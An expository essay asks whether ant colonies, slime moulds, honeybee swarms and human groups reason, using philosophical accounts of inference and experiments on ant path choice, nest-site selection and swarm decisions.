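# Do Ant Colonies, Slime Moulds and Human Groups Reason?

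## What reasoning is, and how it differs from clever group behaviour

Collective intelligence is a group's success at a problem when that success comes from its members interacting or pooling what they know. An ant colony can settle on the shorter of two routes to food. A honeybee swarm can choose a good nest cavity from several its scouts have found, and a slime mould, which has no brain, can connect two pieces of food by a short path through a maze. Human examples include a crowd estimating a quantity and a committee reaching a verdict by argument. The term covers all these cases because it doesn't specify how the group reached its answer.

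Much of what the insects do is swarm behaviour, coordinated group behaviour that arises when members respond to local cues and no one directs the whole. A person who takes the shorter of two roads may have compared their lengths or worked out the route from a map. Does a colony do anything so abstract when it takes the shorter road? The question is hard partly because people often use "intelligent", "rational" and "reasoning" as synonyms. Bateson (2010), reviewing research on animal choice, notes that even "rational" has been used both for the mechanism behind a choice and for its outcome. Evidence that a swarm chooses well is evidence about outcomes, and the mechanism may still be nothing like thought.

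### How a group can do well without a plan

One recurring idea in explanations of swarm behaviour is positive feedback, in which a response makes more of the same response likely. The philosopher J. T. Ismael describes an example in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010). Some slime moulds (not the kind that solves mazes) live as separate cells while food lasts. When food runs short, the cells release a chemical, cAMP, which causes each cell it reaches to produce more. The concentration of cAMP forms a spiral pattern, and each cell moves towards the point where it is highest. The cells therefore gather at the centre of the spiral, although none of them chose the place.

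The other idea is stigmergy, coordination through marks that members leave in their surroundings. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build, with the work already done prompting the next step. An ant's trail of pheromone, a scent that other ants follow, is another such mark. Whenever the followers add their own scent, they also create positive feedback.

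A householder can tell from a line of ants where someone has spilled sugar. Ismael uses this example to distinguish information that a pattern carries from information that any member of the pattern has. The line carries information about where the sugar is, which the householder can use to plan the cleaning. Each ant follows the scent in front of it and, in Ismael's view, does not in any useful sense have information about where the sugar is. Whether the colony has that information remains open.

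### Rational systems that do not reason

Philip Pettit's *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007) distinguishes being rational from reasoning. One example is a small robot on a table top among a number of cylinders. When a cylinder falls over, the robot detects it, rolls across and sets it upright. The robot has states that work like beliefs about where the cylinders are, and another that works like the goal of keeping them upright, and its movements fit both. Within its tiny world the robot is rational. Rationality in this sense means meeting standards of consistency and fit with evidence, and a system can meet those standards without thinking about them, as the robot does.

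Pettit requires more of reasoning. A system reasons when it asks whether its propositions are consistent, or whether some entail another, and lets the answer guide what it goes on to believe. Suppose a woman believes that the bank shuts at four on Fridays and that today is Friday. If she simply hurries, she is acting rationally, but she is thinking only about the bank. She reasons, in Pettit's sense, if she thinks about how the propositions are related. She might ask whether her two beliefs together entail that the bank shuts at four today, or notice that they clash with her plan to go at five and consider which of the three to give up.

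Pettit's definition is clear and demanding, and dogs do not meet it. A dog can keep track of evidence and act sensibly on it, but nothing suggests that it asks whether one proposition follows from another. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, retell a story from the Stoic logician Chrysippus about a dog that chases a rabbit to a fork with three paths. The dog sniffs at two of the paths, finds no scent on either, then runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have argued "this or that or the other; not this, not that; so the other". Chrysippus eventually decided that the dog was doing something simpler. Even if the dog had eliminated the two paths in its head, it would not be reasoning on Pettit's definition unless it also considered whether the elimination was a good argument.

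That seems too strict to many people who study animals, and there is also a more general worry. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, discusses a related requirement, the philosopher Paul Boghossian's "taking condition": a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. If this taking is itself a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like another premise. The enlarged set of premises then needs a further belief that it supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll saw this problem in 1895. It seems that a thinker must make some steps without such a belief. Pettit can accept this, because he sees reasoning as an extra check that rests on underlying rational processes. But the regress does count against the idea that explicit checking is what makes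 a step an inference.

### Inference without language

Less demanding accounts start from what animals can do. The comparative psychologist Josep Call reported the standard experiment in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes* (2004). He tested 30 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, putting food in one of two cups and letting the ape look into a cup or hear him shake it. In the key condition, the ape learned only about the empty cup, by seeing nothing inside or hearing no rattle. As a group, the apes then chose the other cup, though they had neither seen nor heard the food. Control tests showed that the apes had no general preference for noisy cups and had not learned to use the sound as a cue during the study. Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the noise.

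This looks like disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B. But the ape may only be avoiding a cup it knows to be empty. Call rejects that reading in *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes’ responses*, and Engelmann and colleagues also consider it a weak alternative. They cite a variant in which the experimenter hides an apple in one cup and a banana in the other, then shows the ape one of the fruits outside its cup. The ape never sees an empty cup, yet it still chooses the one with food.

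A rival explanation they take more seriously is that the ape represents "maybe A" and "maybe B" separately, with no link between them. When A turns out to be empty, only "maybe B" remains. The ape then picks B because B might hold food, without understanding that it now must.

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda reason deductively. The chimpanzees passed a task with two cups. In a task with three cups, one piece of food was certain to be in cup A, and another was in either B or C. An animal that can tell a certainty from a possibility should choose A, but the chimpanzees did not do so above the chance level, which the experimenters set at one half. In a task with four cups in two pairs, each pair hiding one piece of food, they chose the logically correct cup more often than in a control condition without the pairing. The researchers nonetheless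 judged that the results as a whole fit non-deductive accounts best.

José Luis Bermúdez (2006), in *Animal reasoning and proto-logic*, proposes a non-deductive account in which animals have analogues of familiar forms of reasoning that use no logical concepts and do not depend on sentence-like structure. Butterfill (2004), reviewing Bermúdez's book *Thinking without Words*, explains one of these, "protonegation". It applies only to a predicate, whereas ordinary negation applies to a whole thought, as in "it is not the case that the food is in the cup". An ape might therefore represent absence as the contrary of presence, and move from "absent here" to "present there" without the concept of *not*. Melis mentions another proposal, by Michael Rescorla, in which the animal updates something like a mental map by shifting probabilities across it.

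Melis argues that even on these readings the apes hold representations that can be accurate or inaccurate, and accept new ones on the basis of old ones, which is close to what people do when they form beliefs. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, likewise deny that inference requires language or explicit rule-following, and they propose a model of inference with several dimensions.

Bermúdez and Pettit agree, however, that only creatures with a public language can think about their own thoughts. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* (2007), Bermúdez argues that a sentence must carry a thought before it can become the object of another thought. Butterfill objects that Bermúdez reaches this conclusion by ruling out other things that might carry a thought, which does not explain why thinking about thoughts should depend on sentences used for communication.

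If the looser accounts are right, lack of language does not by itself disqualify an ant colony from reasoning. But both the looser and stricter accounts hold that reasoning means moving from represented premises to a conclusion because of how they are related, so something in the system has to represent the premises. The ape has a brain that can combine "not in this cup" with "in one of the two". It is much less obvious where in a colony premises could be combined.

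### The trail and the map

Ismael distinguishes two kinds of complex system. In a self-organising system, order comes from parts that respond locally, and no part collects information about the whole. Ismael's standard examples are termite colonies and free markets. A self-governing system, such as Ismael's example of a ship, gathers information about itself and its surroundings into a model and uses that model to guide its behaviour.

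The ship's crew take sightings and read instruments. Someone plots the ship's position on a map, compares it with the destination and picks a direction, and orders go out to the people who handle the sails and the rudder. As the ship moves, what the crew see changes, and their next readings update the map. Ismael stipulates that nobody aboard, not even the officers, has a view of the whole operation. Each sailor follows a simple local script, and the information comes together only on the map.

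No sailor knows what the ship is doing, yet the ship is Ismael's paradigm of self-governance. So the fact that no ant knows what the colony is doing doesn't show, as people often argue, that the colony cannot be thinking. One has to find out whether the colony contains anything that does for it what the map does for the ship.

A network of scent trails carries information about the whole colony's activity and guides each ant. Ismael argues that it still falls short of a model, because nothing has collected the information and put it into a form that separates where things are from where the system itself is. On a map, the ship's position is a movable point, and the crew can use the same map to reach a new port. A trail leads to a place where ants have already found food and is no use for planning a journey anywhere else.

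Ismael concludes from this that the two kinds of system differ in their response functions, meaning which response goes with which stimulus. In a self-organising system the response function is fixed or changes only slowly, as when an animal needs many repetitions to learn a new reaction. A self-governing system can change its response function from one moment to the next, because its response depends on where it takes itself to be and what it is trying to reach. A ship may turn left at a lighthouse on one voyage and carry on past it on another. Ant colonies and schools of fish, by contrast, should behave in more or less the same way whenever outside conditions are the same.

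Ismael supports this strong claim with an argument about how such systems are built, not with experiments on colonies. Biologists would have to find out whether real colonies are so inflexible. Ismael also grants that theorists have no agreed definition of self-organisation, and that nearly every actual self-governing system, including the human body, runs mostly on self-organisation with a layer of self-governance on top.

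We cannot infer the model from the intricacy of the behaviour alone. Herbert Simon observed that an ant's winding path owes its complexity to the ground the ant walks over, while the ant itself may be very simple. Ismael thinks that a self-governing system's behaviour is more complex than the stimuli it receives, but admits in a footnote that this does not prove self-governance. A system with randomness in it can also produce behaviour more complex than its input. There is also no neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is, since that depends on which differences the system can register. So the architecture of a termite mound, however elaborate, cannot by itself show that the colony had a plan.

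Daniel Dennett, Ismael's main opponent, would say that there is no dividing line to find. He thinks people describe termite colonies and one another as having beliefs and goals because the description predicts behaviour well, and that there is no threshold at which it stops being a convenient way of talking and becomes literally true. Ismael replies that the map makes a detectable difference. It allows flexibility from moment to moment, and it gives outsiders a single place to intervene, which an ant colony lacks. For example, a legislature can change what every branch of a company sells by dealing with its head office.

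### Relations between relations

A system could have a map and still think only about particular things. Much of human reasoning is more abstract. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008), part of a dispute about animals, distinguishes noticing that two things are alike from noticing that two relations are alike. A bird does not look like a dog, and a nest does not look much like a doghouse, but even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. They grasp a relation between relations. High-order reasoning is reasoning of this type, about abstract relations, rules or one's own conclusions.

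Penn and his co-authors hold that only humans have this ability. They argue this largely by showing how an animal can pass an apparently abstract test by simpler means. In one common test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the first pair is mixed, it has to choose a mixed pair. An animal could pass without grasping sameness and difference as such, by registering how much variety each display contains and choosing the display with a similar amount.

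An experiment suggests that baboons judge whether icons are the same or different by how much variety they see. Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people to distinguish displays of 16 identical icons from displays of 16 different ones, and both species learned the task. When the researchers reduced the displays to two icons, the people still did well. The baboons did well when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different. Two different icons contain very little variety, so an animal that relies on variety will have trouble distinguishing them from two identical ones.

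The same lesson comes from a task in which a monkey uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap. After about 90 trials, one capuchin out of four had learned to push the food away from the trap. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the hole faced upwards and could catch nothing, the monkey still avoided it. It had learned to push food away from the hole, apparently without learning anything about why things fall.

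Other researchers think that *Darwin's mistake* goes too far. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that Penn and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that the ability to handle relations is central to human intelligence but consider language and other symbol systems equally important. A philosophical thesis, *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, argues that crows and amazon parrots must be aware of abstract sameness and difference because they succeed at relational matching tasks. This argument works only if success on such a task requires the abstract concept, which Penn and colleagues deny.

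We can use the method without settling whether humans are unique. To show that it has the relation "shorter than", a colony would have to do more than take the shorter of two branches. It would have to apply that relation to something new, where its old reactions don't help.

### Four tests

These accounts disagree about where reasoning starts, but each picks out something that an experimenter or an observer can look for in a group.

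1. Pooling: does the group combine scattered information into a whole that no member has? The test comes from Ismael, who says that ant colonies and other self-organising systems do no pooling or integration.
2. Model: does the group store information in a form that it can use for a new goal, as the ship's crew can use their map to reach a new port? This is also Ismael's.
3. Transfer: does the group apply an abstract relation to new material? The source is Penn and colleagues.
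4. Self-check: does the group find inconsistencies among its own conclusions and repair them? This is what Pettit's definition of reasoning requires.

The pooling test is looser in one respect than Ismael's account, on which it is based. Ismael has in mind a process that brings information together in one place, so a colony without a centre fails by definition. The test requires only that the group's choice depend on a combination of information that no member has, wherever the combining happens, so that experiments can determine whether a group passes.

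The tests form a scale. A group that only pools information is slightly more than a collection of individuals, while one that repairs its own contradictions meets the strictest standard anyone in this debate has proposed. Many cases will fall in between, and whether to call them reasoning depends partly on which account of inference one accepts. Call's apes might well count as reasoning on Melis's view, but they would fail Pettit's test. It would be a mistake to choose the definition first and read the answer off it. The baboons also show that a right answer is not enough to pass. One has to ask how the group reached it and whether a simpler process would have produced the same result.

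Even when reasoning clearly takes place in a group, the group may not be what reasons. Suppose a committee is about to approve two contradictory motions, and its treasurer spots the problem and talks the others out of it. The outcome is intelligent, but the treasurer did the reasoning. Now suppose the committee has a standing procedure for comparing its majority decisions and reopening any that conflict, such as a straw vote before the final one. The check is then part of how the group works and does not depend on one alert member. Each case therefore raises three separate questions: whether the behaviour is intelligent, whether it is reasoning, and whether the group is what reasons. Philosophers disagree about the third even for the committee with the procedure, since people still have to carry it out. By contrast, hardly anyone supposes that a single ant reasons its way to the shorter path,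 so any reasoning would have to be the colony's.

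## Ants finding the shorter path

The standard experiment on path choice in ants uses a bridge that forks and joins up again. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues (1989) put such a bridge between a laboratory colony of Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) and its food, with one branch twice as long as the other. Within minutes most of the ants were using the short branch. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016) reports that more than 80% of the ants took the short branch in 13 of 14 trials. In no trial did more than 80% take the long branch.

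The researchers also tried branches of equal length. In 23 of 26 trials, more than 80% of the ants used the same branch. They favoured one branch in 10 of those trials and the other in 13, about what a coin toss would give. A colony therefore settles on one branch almost as firmly when neither is shorter.

### Why the short branch wins

Argentine ants lay pheromone on the way to the food and on the way back, and at a fork they tend to take the branch with the stronger scent. Suppose, as in von Thienen's simulations, that the short branch takes 20 steps to cross and the long one 40, and that one ant leaves the nest at every step. At first neither branch has any scent, so the ants choose at random. After 20 steps, the first ant on the short branch reaches the food, while any ant on the long branch is at most halfway along.

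The ant with food turns back and reaches the fork at the far end of the bridge. No ant has yet come out of the long branch, so the only scent at that fork is on the short branch, and the ant will probably go back that way. It reaches the nest at about step 40, just as the first ants on the long branch reach the food. It has now marked the short branch in both directions, so ants leaving the nest after that find more scent on the short branch. More of them take it, and they mark it too.

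No ant compares the lengths of the two branches. As Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz (2007) explain in *The biological principles of swarm intelligence*, the shape of the bridge creates a small initial difference and positive feedback amplifies it. When the branches are equally long, the feedback amplifies whatever lead arises by chance.

Other ant species select the shorter path differently. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that colonies of *Lasius niger*, the black garden ant, also select the shorter of two paths, but that laying trail in both directions contributed much less to the selection than U-turns. Some ants turned back partway, and the proportion that did so depended on which path they were on. Individual ants' reactions to the path therefore account for much of the selection in this species.

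### A formula for the next ant

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues described the choice at a fork with a formula, which they published in 1990. The probability that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

where A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch. The numbers stand in for the amount of scent, on the assumption that every ant leaves the same amount and none of it evaporates. The constant k determines how much traffic it takes before the scent makes much difference, and n determines how sharply the ants favour the stronger trail. The group set k = 20 and n = 2, choosing values that made simulated colonies behave as much like real ones as possible.

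If 30 ants have taken A and 10 have taken B, the probability that the next ant takes A is 50² / (50² + 30²), or about 0.74. That is close to the 75% of earlier ants that chose A, so the lead roughly holds. If 100 have taken A and 20 have taken B, the probability is 120² / (120² + 40²), or 0.90. That is higher than the 83% of earlier ants that chose A, so the lead tends to grow. With these values of k and n, a small lead tends to fade until about 40 ants have crossed, and to grow after that.

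The formula has no term for branch length. Length matters only because it affects how soon ants come back along a branch, and so how fast A and B increase.

The formula fits the experiments only roughly. With the original values, 66% of simulated colonies had more than 80% of their ants on the short branch, compared with 93% of the real trials. Von Thienen and three colleagues then measured how ants respond to known concentrations of pheromone. They found that the exponent n was about 1.06 when both branches carried pheromone and 0.52 when only one did. In later simulations with these more realistic values, only 44% of colonies had more than 80% of their ants on the short branch.

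Von Thienen's group had more success with a response curve from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus. The curve follows Weber's law, under which the ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on the ratio between them. Argentine ants also lay more pheromone on the way back from food than on the way out. When the simulated ants laid four times as much on the return trip, 72% of the colonies strongly preferred the short branch, and further assumptions raised this to 89%. These corrections don't change the basic explanation that earlier returns give the short branch a lead and the trail amplifies it.

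### When the trail holds the colony back

Because this process amplifies early leads, it can also keep a colony on the longer path. In another experiment, Goss and colleagues gave colonies only the long branch at first and added the short one after 30 minutes. A few ants used the short branch, but most traffic stayed on the long one. Under the formula, if 200 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, the next ant has a 400 / 48,800 chance of taking the short one, which is less than 1%. A person who could see both branches would have an obvious reason to switch.

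Ants that don't follow the trail help a colony recover from a bad start. Von Thienen's group ran simulations in which the first ant always took the long branch. When 11% of the ants ignored the scent however strong it was, 51% of the colonies ended up with more than 80% of their ants on the short branch. When every ant responded to a strong trail, none of the colonies did.

The best-known failure of trail-following occurs in army ants, which are almost blind and keep together by following the scent and touch of the ants in front. This works well on raids, which can involve more than 200,000 workers in the species *Eciton burchelli*. But if a group is cut off from the rest of the colony, the ants at its head may run into the trail of those at the back and start to follow it. The column then closes into a circle, which biologists call an ant mill. Each lap adds more scent, and the ants can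 keep circling until they die of exhaustion. Every ant is behaving as it would on a successful raid, and the group cannot detect that the trail leads nowhere.

### The Towers of Hanoi

Results like the one with the late short branch led many biologists to think that ants which recruit by trail cannot adapt once a trail is established. *Optimisation in a natural system* (Reid, Sumpter and Beekman, 2011) challenged this view with a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three rods to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers drew every arrangement of three discs as a junction and every legal move as a path between junctions. They joined this diagram to its mirror image and built the result as a maze one metre long, with the nest at one end and sugar solution at the other. The maze had 32,768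 routes that did not involve turning back, and the two shortest ran along its outer edges.

Reid and his co-authors tested 60 colonies of Argentine ants, half with 500 workers and half with 1,000. Half of the colonies of each size first had at least two hours in the empty maze, when they could lay what the researchers call exploration pheromone. After an hour with food in the maze, 93% of the colonies that had formed a clear trail were using a shortest route, except among the small colonies with no earlier access, where only 43% were.

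The researchers then blocked the route the ants were using most. An hour later, at least 90% of the colonies that had explored the maze beforehand had found the shortest remaining route, compared with 73 to 79% of those that had not. Earlier exposure also led to shorter trail networks with fewer detours.

In an open version of the maze, where all forward routes were equally long, the ants strongly preferred the outside edges. The shortest routes in the Hanoi maze also ran along the edges, so the team tested whether this preference could explain the ants' success. They gave 24 other colonies the original maze for an hour, then closed both edge routes and opened a bridge in the middle. Some colonies had stopped foraging by the end of the second hour, probably because they had eaten enough. Of those that still had a trail, all seven with earlier exposure and six of the seven without it were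 using a shortest route, which a preference for edges cannot explain.

When ants met the block, the strongest scent led back the way they had come, but instead of following it, they searched nearby for a way round. Their first detour zigzagged across the maze. As more ants took the better route, the scent on the detour evaporated faster than ants renewed it, and the detour disappeared. Reid and his co-authors suspect that an internal sense of direction also helps individual ants, which would mean that the scent trail doesn't explain all of the recovery.

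This is good evidence against the idea that trails make colonies rigid, though it doesn't overturn the result with the late short branch. A blocked trail no longer leads to food, but a colony offered a shortcut still has a trail that does. The Hanoi colonies did give up a working detour for a shorter route, but the detour was less than an hour old. *Solving the Towers of Hanoi* (2013), which compares ants with a slime mould, hypothesises that positive feedback is stronger in ants, making them better at converging on the shortest path but more constrained by the history of their networks.

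### What the trail records about length

The scent at a fork is a record of traffic. On a bridge with unequal branches, an observer who knows how the ants behave can use it to work out which branch is probably shorter. It is less clear that the scent represents this for the colony. When the branches are equal, one still ends up with a much stronger trail. When the short branch is added late, the long one has the stronger trail. If a stronger trail meant "this branch is shorter", the colony would be wrong in both cases, yet it does not later behave as if it had made an error. It seems better to regard the trail as directing ants along a route without representing how that route compares with another.

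If the trail carries information about the branches, that information is about how soon ants return. One could test this by delaying ants on the short branch so that crossing it takes longer than crossing the long one. The explanation above predicts that the colony would then settle on the long branch, because ants taking it would return first.

Even so, the colony passes the pooling test. Its choice depends on the crossing times of many ants on both branches, and no ant has that information. The journeys are combined in the scent on the ground, which is in effect a running total. An ant at the fork can smell that total but can't detect the individual journeys that produced it.

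Exploration pheromone makes the model test harder to judge. Ants lay it before there is any food, and it later helps the colony reach food and get round a block. Ismael's objection to treating a trail as a map, that it leads only to food already found, therefore does not obviously apply. The pheromone looks like information stored for a goal the colony didn't yet have. But Reid and his co-authors found that single ants walked faster on a marked maze, at 10.6 millimetres a second compared with 8.6 on a clean one, and turned faster too. They attribute at least part of the colony's improvement to this. The marks may therefore help by changing how ants move, without storing anything about the layout. A better test would be to let a colony explore a maze, put food in different places on different days, and see whether it reached each place more directly than a colony whose maze carried the same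 amount of scent spread evenly.

The Hanoi maze does not show that ant colonies can transfer what they learn to a new problem. A person can learn to solve the original puzzle, a classic exercise in abstract thinking, by a general rule: move all the discs but the largest out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top. The rule takes seven moves with three discs and works just as well with four, where it takes 15. The ants had no discs and no rules to follow, because the researchers had already turned the puzzle into a problem about paths. A colony given the four-disc version would have to start again with a new maze and new trails. The bridge experiments do not show transfer either, since none tested whether a colony that had settled on one short branch did better on its next bridge.

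Colonies correct some bad choices, as when scent evaporates from a detour or ants that ignore the trail find something better. But scent also evaporates from good trails, and ants wander off those too. These experiments provide no evidence that a colony revises one conclusion because it conflicts with another, which the self-check test requires. Army ants caught in a mill keep circling, which they would not do if the column could make such revisions.

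## Ants and honeybees choosing a new home

On a forked bridge, ants that take the short branch come back sooner, and this difference in timing is enough to steer the colony to that branch. Return times do not show which nest site is better, because a good cavity may be further away than a poor one, and its darkness or narrow entrance does not bring ants back any faster. Some ants have to inspect the sites, and the colony has to combine their separate assessments and move to one site. A honeybee swarm has the same problem. Biologists have compared ant colonies with single ants on the same choices, and have written equations for how a swarm decides.

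### How a rock ant colony moves

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in rock crevices, hollow twigs and acorns, in colonies of a few hundred workers at most. These homes break easily, and biologists can make a colony move in the laboratory by taking the roof off its nest. Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki note in *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice* (2024) that about a quarter of the workers are scouts. A scout that finds a cavity goes inside and assesses features such as its darkness, ceiling height and entrance width.

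If the site is good enough, the scout returns to the old nest and leads one other ant to it. This trip, called a tandem run, is slow because the follower has to keep up with the leader. The follower inspects the site for itself and may then lead another ant there. Ants start recruiting later for poor sites than for good ones, so they accumulate faster at the good ones.

A colony commits to a site once the number of ants there reaches a quorum. The recruiters then mostly stop leading others and instead carry the remaining workers, the brood and the queen to the new nest. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* that the move speeds up as the new nest fills, which is another case of positive feedback.

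Elva Robinson and colleagues at the University of Bristol fitted rock ants with tiny radio tags and offered their colonies a poor nest nearby and a good one nine times further away. According to PCT's *How house hunting ants choose the best home*, the colonies chose the good nest even though very few ants had compared the two directly.

A simple rule can produce this result. Suppose 100 scouts reach the poor nest first, and a scout accepts a poor nest 30% of the time and a good one 80% of the time. Thirty scouts settle on the poor nest. If the other 70 keep searching and find the good nest, 56 of them accept it. The good nest now has nearly twice as much support, even though each ant has only judged whether the nest it was visiting was good enough.

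In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) used mathematical analysis and simulations to show that a threshold rule can account for the colonies' choices. Earlier explanations held that scouts compare nests directly and hesitate longer over poor ones. With a threshold rule, a scout may only seem to hesitate, because it rejects a poor nest at first and accepts it on a later visit. Thresholds may also differ between ants. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes work by O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues in which workers differed in how long they stayed in a potential nest, a sign that some were harder to satisfy than others. In their simulations, this variety helped colonies choose well without direct comparisons.

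### A decoy that misleads ants but not colonies

A shopper who cannot decide between two products may choose one of them when the shop adds a third that is plainly worse. The first two products have not changed, so a consistent chooser would ignore the third. This is called the decoy effect, and honeybees and hummingbirds show it when choosing between sources of nectar.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a 2009 experiment in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt gave 26 colonies of acorn ants, *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, a choice between two nests. Nest A was dark inside, which these ants like, but had a wide entrance that would be hard to defend. Nest B had a narrow entrance but was bright. The colonies split about equally between them. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but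 was even brighter.

An animal that compares nests in pairs might now lean towards B, which is clearly better than this decoy because it is darker and has the same kind of entrance. A is also darker than the decoy, but its entrance is wider, so it is better only if darkness matters more than the entrance. Neither this decoy nor any other affected the colonies' choices.

That result alone could mean that individual *Temnothorax* ants are immune to decoys. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested this by giving the same difficult choice to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good nests depending on their experience of the decoy, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without it.

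Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows only one of the options and so has nothing to compare it with. Suppose 120 scouts divide equally between nests A and B, and half the visitors to each nest accept it. Each nest then has 30 supporters. When a decoy is added, 40 scouts visit each of the three nests. If a tenth of its visitors accept the decoy, it gains four supporters, while A and B have 20 each. The decoy has taken the same number of supporters from A and B, and has not made either of them look better. A lone ant has to visit the nests itself, so the decoy can affect how it judges the others.

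In this example the decoy takes equal numbers of scouts from A and B. A decoy right beside B might intercept more of B's visitors, and the colony's preference could then change without any ant comparing sites. The simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* still support the main idea, because a third, inferior option altered the choices of some units but not the group's preference between the other two.

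Other groups may not be so consistent. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) argues that positive feedback can make a group's preferences look irrational when the options change, and describes *Temnothorax* colonies as immune to this only in some situations. It is safer to attribute the colonies' consistency to how the ants divide the work of inspection than to group decision-making in general.

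### When colonies do better and when they do worse

Dividing the work also helps when there are many nests to inspect. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (2012), Sasaki and Pratt gave colonies and isolated ants either two nests or eight. Half of the nests were unsuitable in both cases, according to ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*. Colonies did equally well with two or eight nests, but isolated ants did much worse with eight, choosing a good nest only 50% of the time, which Science News notes is no better than chance. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two sites, so having more options hardly changed its task.

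But a colony can do worse than a single ant when one nest is clearly better. In 2013, Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues gave colonies and lone ants a choice between a nest in constant darkness and one whose brightness the researchers could adjust. When the two nests were almost equally dark, colonies were more likely than lone ants to choose the better, darker one. When the second nest was brightly lit, lone ants chose the dark nest 90% of the time and colonies only 80%, as Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds*.

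*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann, 2013) explains both results by positive feedback. When the nests are similar, a slightly higher rate of recruitment to the darker one grows into a large lead, and individual ants' mistakes matter little. When one nest is much worse, a lone ant that visits both will notice. But a colony can still choose the worse nest if many scouts happen to find it early and reach a quorum there, since those ants may not know the other nest exists. Most ants in a colony don't compare nests, which accounts for both the colony's consistency in the decoy experiments and its errors here.

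How long a choice takes is another clue to how it happens. An animal that weighs two options against each other should take longer than one with a single option. If instead the first option to gather enough support wins, a second option should shorten the decision. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, timed colonies and isolated ants of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, giving them a good nest, a poor nest or both. They counted a decision as complete when the ants had moved the brood. Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, and colonies took less time.

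If the two nests race for support, the poor nest's wins should be quick, because it can beat the good nest only when it happens to gather support unusually fast. Colonies offered both nests chose the poor one in about 18% of trials, and did so significantly faster than colonies offered only the poor nest. The predicted difference is smaller for the good nest, which would usually win anyway, and the researchers found no difference in that case.

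Racing may also lead a colony to use its time more sensibly. When two options are nearly the same, choosing the worse one does little harm, so there is less reason to deliberate, yet people tend to take longer over such choices. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) reports that lone rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) also take longer when the nests are similar, but colonies decide faster.

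That pattern may not extend to choices that involve several features. Chan and colleagues gave each of 10 acorn ant colonies six pairs of nests that differed in brightness, ceiling height, entrance width or some combination of these. The colonies were more likely to choose the nest that the researchers expected to be better when the nests differed in all three features than when they differed in one, but the time they took did not change significantly. The colonies were small, with 14 to 35 workers each. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from brightness, which outweighed the other features in two of the tests.

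Lone ants did poorly in these experiments, but a *Temnothorax* worker rarely has to choose a home without its colony, as Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 paper. The experiments gave a single ant a job that many ants would normally share, so they are better evidence about what sharing the job achieves than about how clever an ant is.

### How a honeybee swarm decides

In spring, several thousand honeybees leave their hive with the queen and form a cluster nearby. Several hundred of the oldest bees then scout for a new home. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns to the cluster and does a waggle dance, repeatedly running forward while shaking its body and then circling back. The direction and length of the run indicate where the site is. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves.

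Scouts dance more for better sites, but each scout dances less after every trip to the same site and eventually stops. A site therefore keeps its support only if its dancers recruit new scouts faster than the old ones stop. When the scouts at one site reach a quorum, they start making a piping sound on the cluster, which prompts the other bees to prepare for flight.

Scouts also interfere with one another's dances by giving stop signals, in which a scout butts a dancer with its head while producing a brief vibration. For *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues filmed 40 dancers on two swarms. Twenty-three of them received a total of 109 stop signals, and on average they stopped dancing 36 seconds after the signals began.

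This could have been a coincidence if stop signals and the end of a dance both became more likely as the dance went on. The team therefore recorded 525 stop signals during 109 dances on three more swarms. If the signals had no effect, long dances should have had many of them around the middle, but even in long dances they came mostly near the end. That is fairly good evidence that the signals stop the dancing, although the researchers did not deliver any signals themselves.

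To find out which scouts were sending stop signals to which dancers, researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities and put out two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were still deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. Unmarked dancers in earlier swarms had also received stop signals, so the bees could not have been relying on the paint. They may have recognised scouts from the other box by their smell or by the location their dances indicated.

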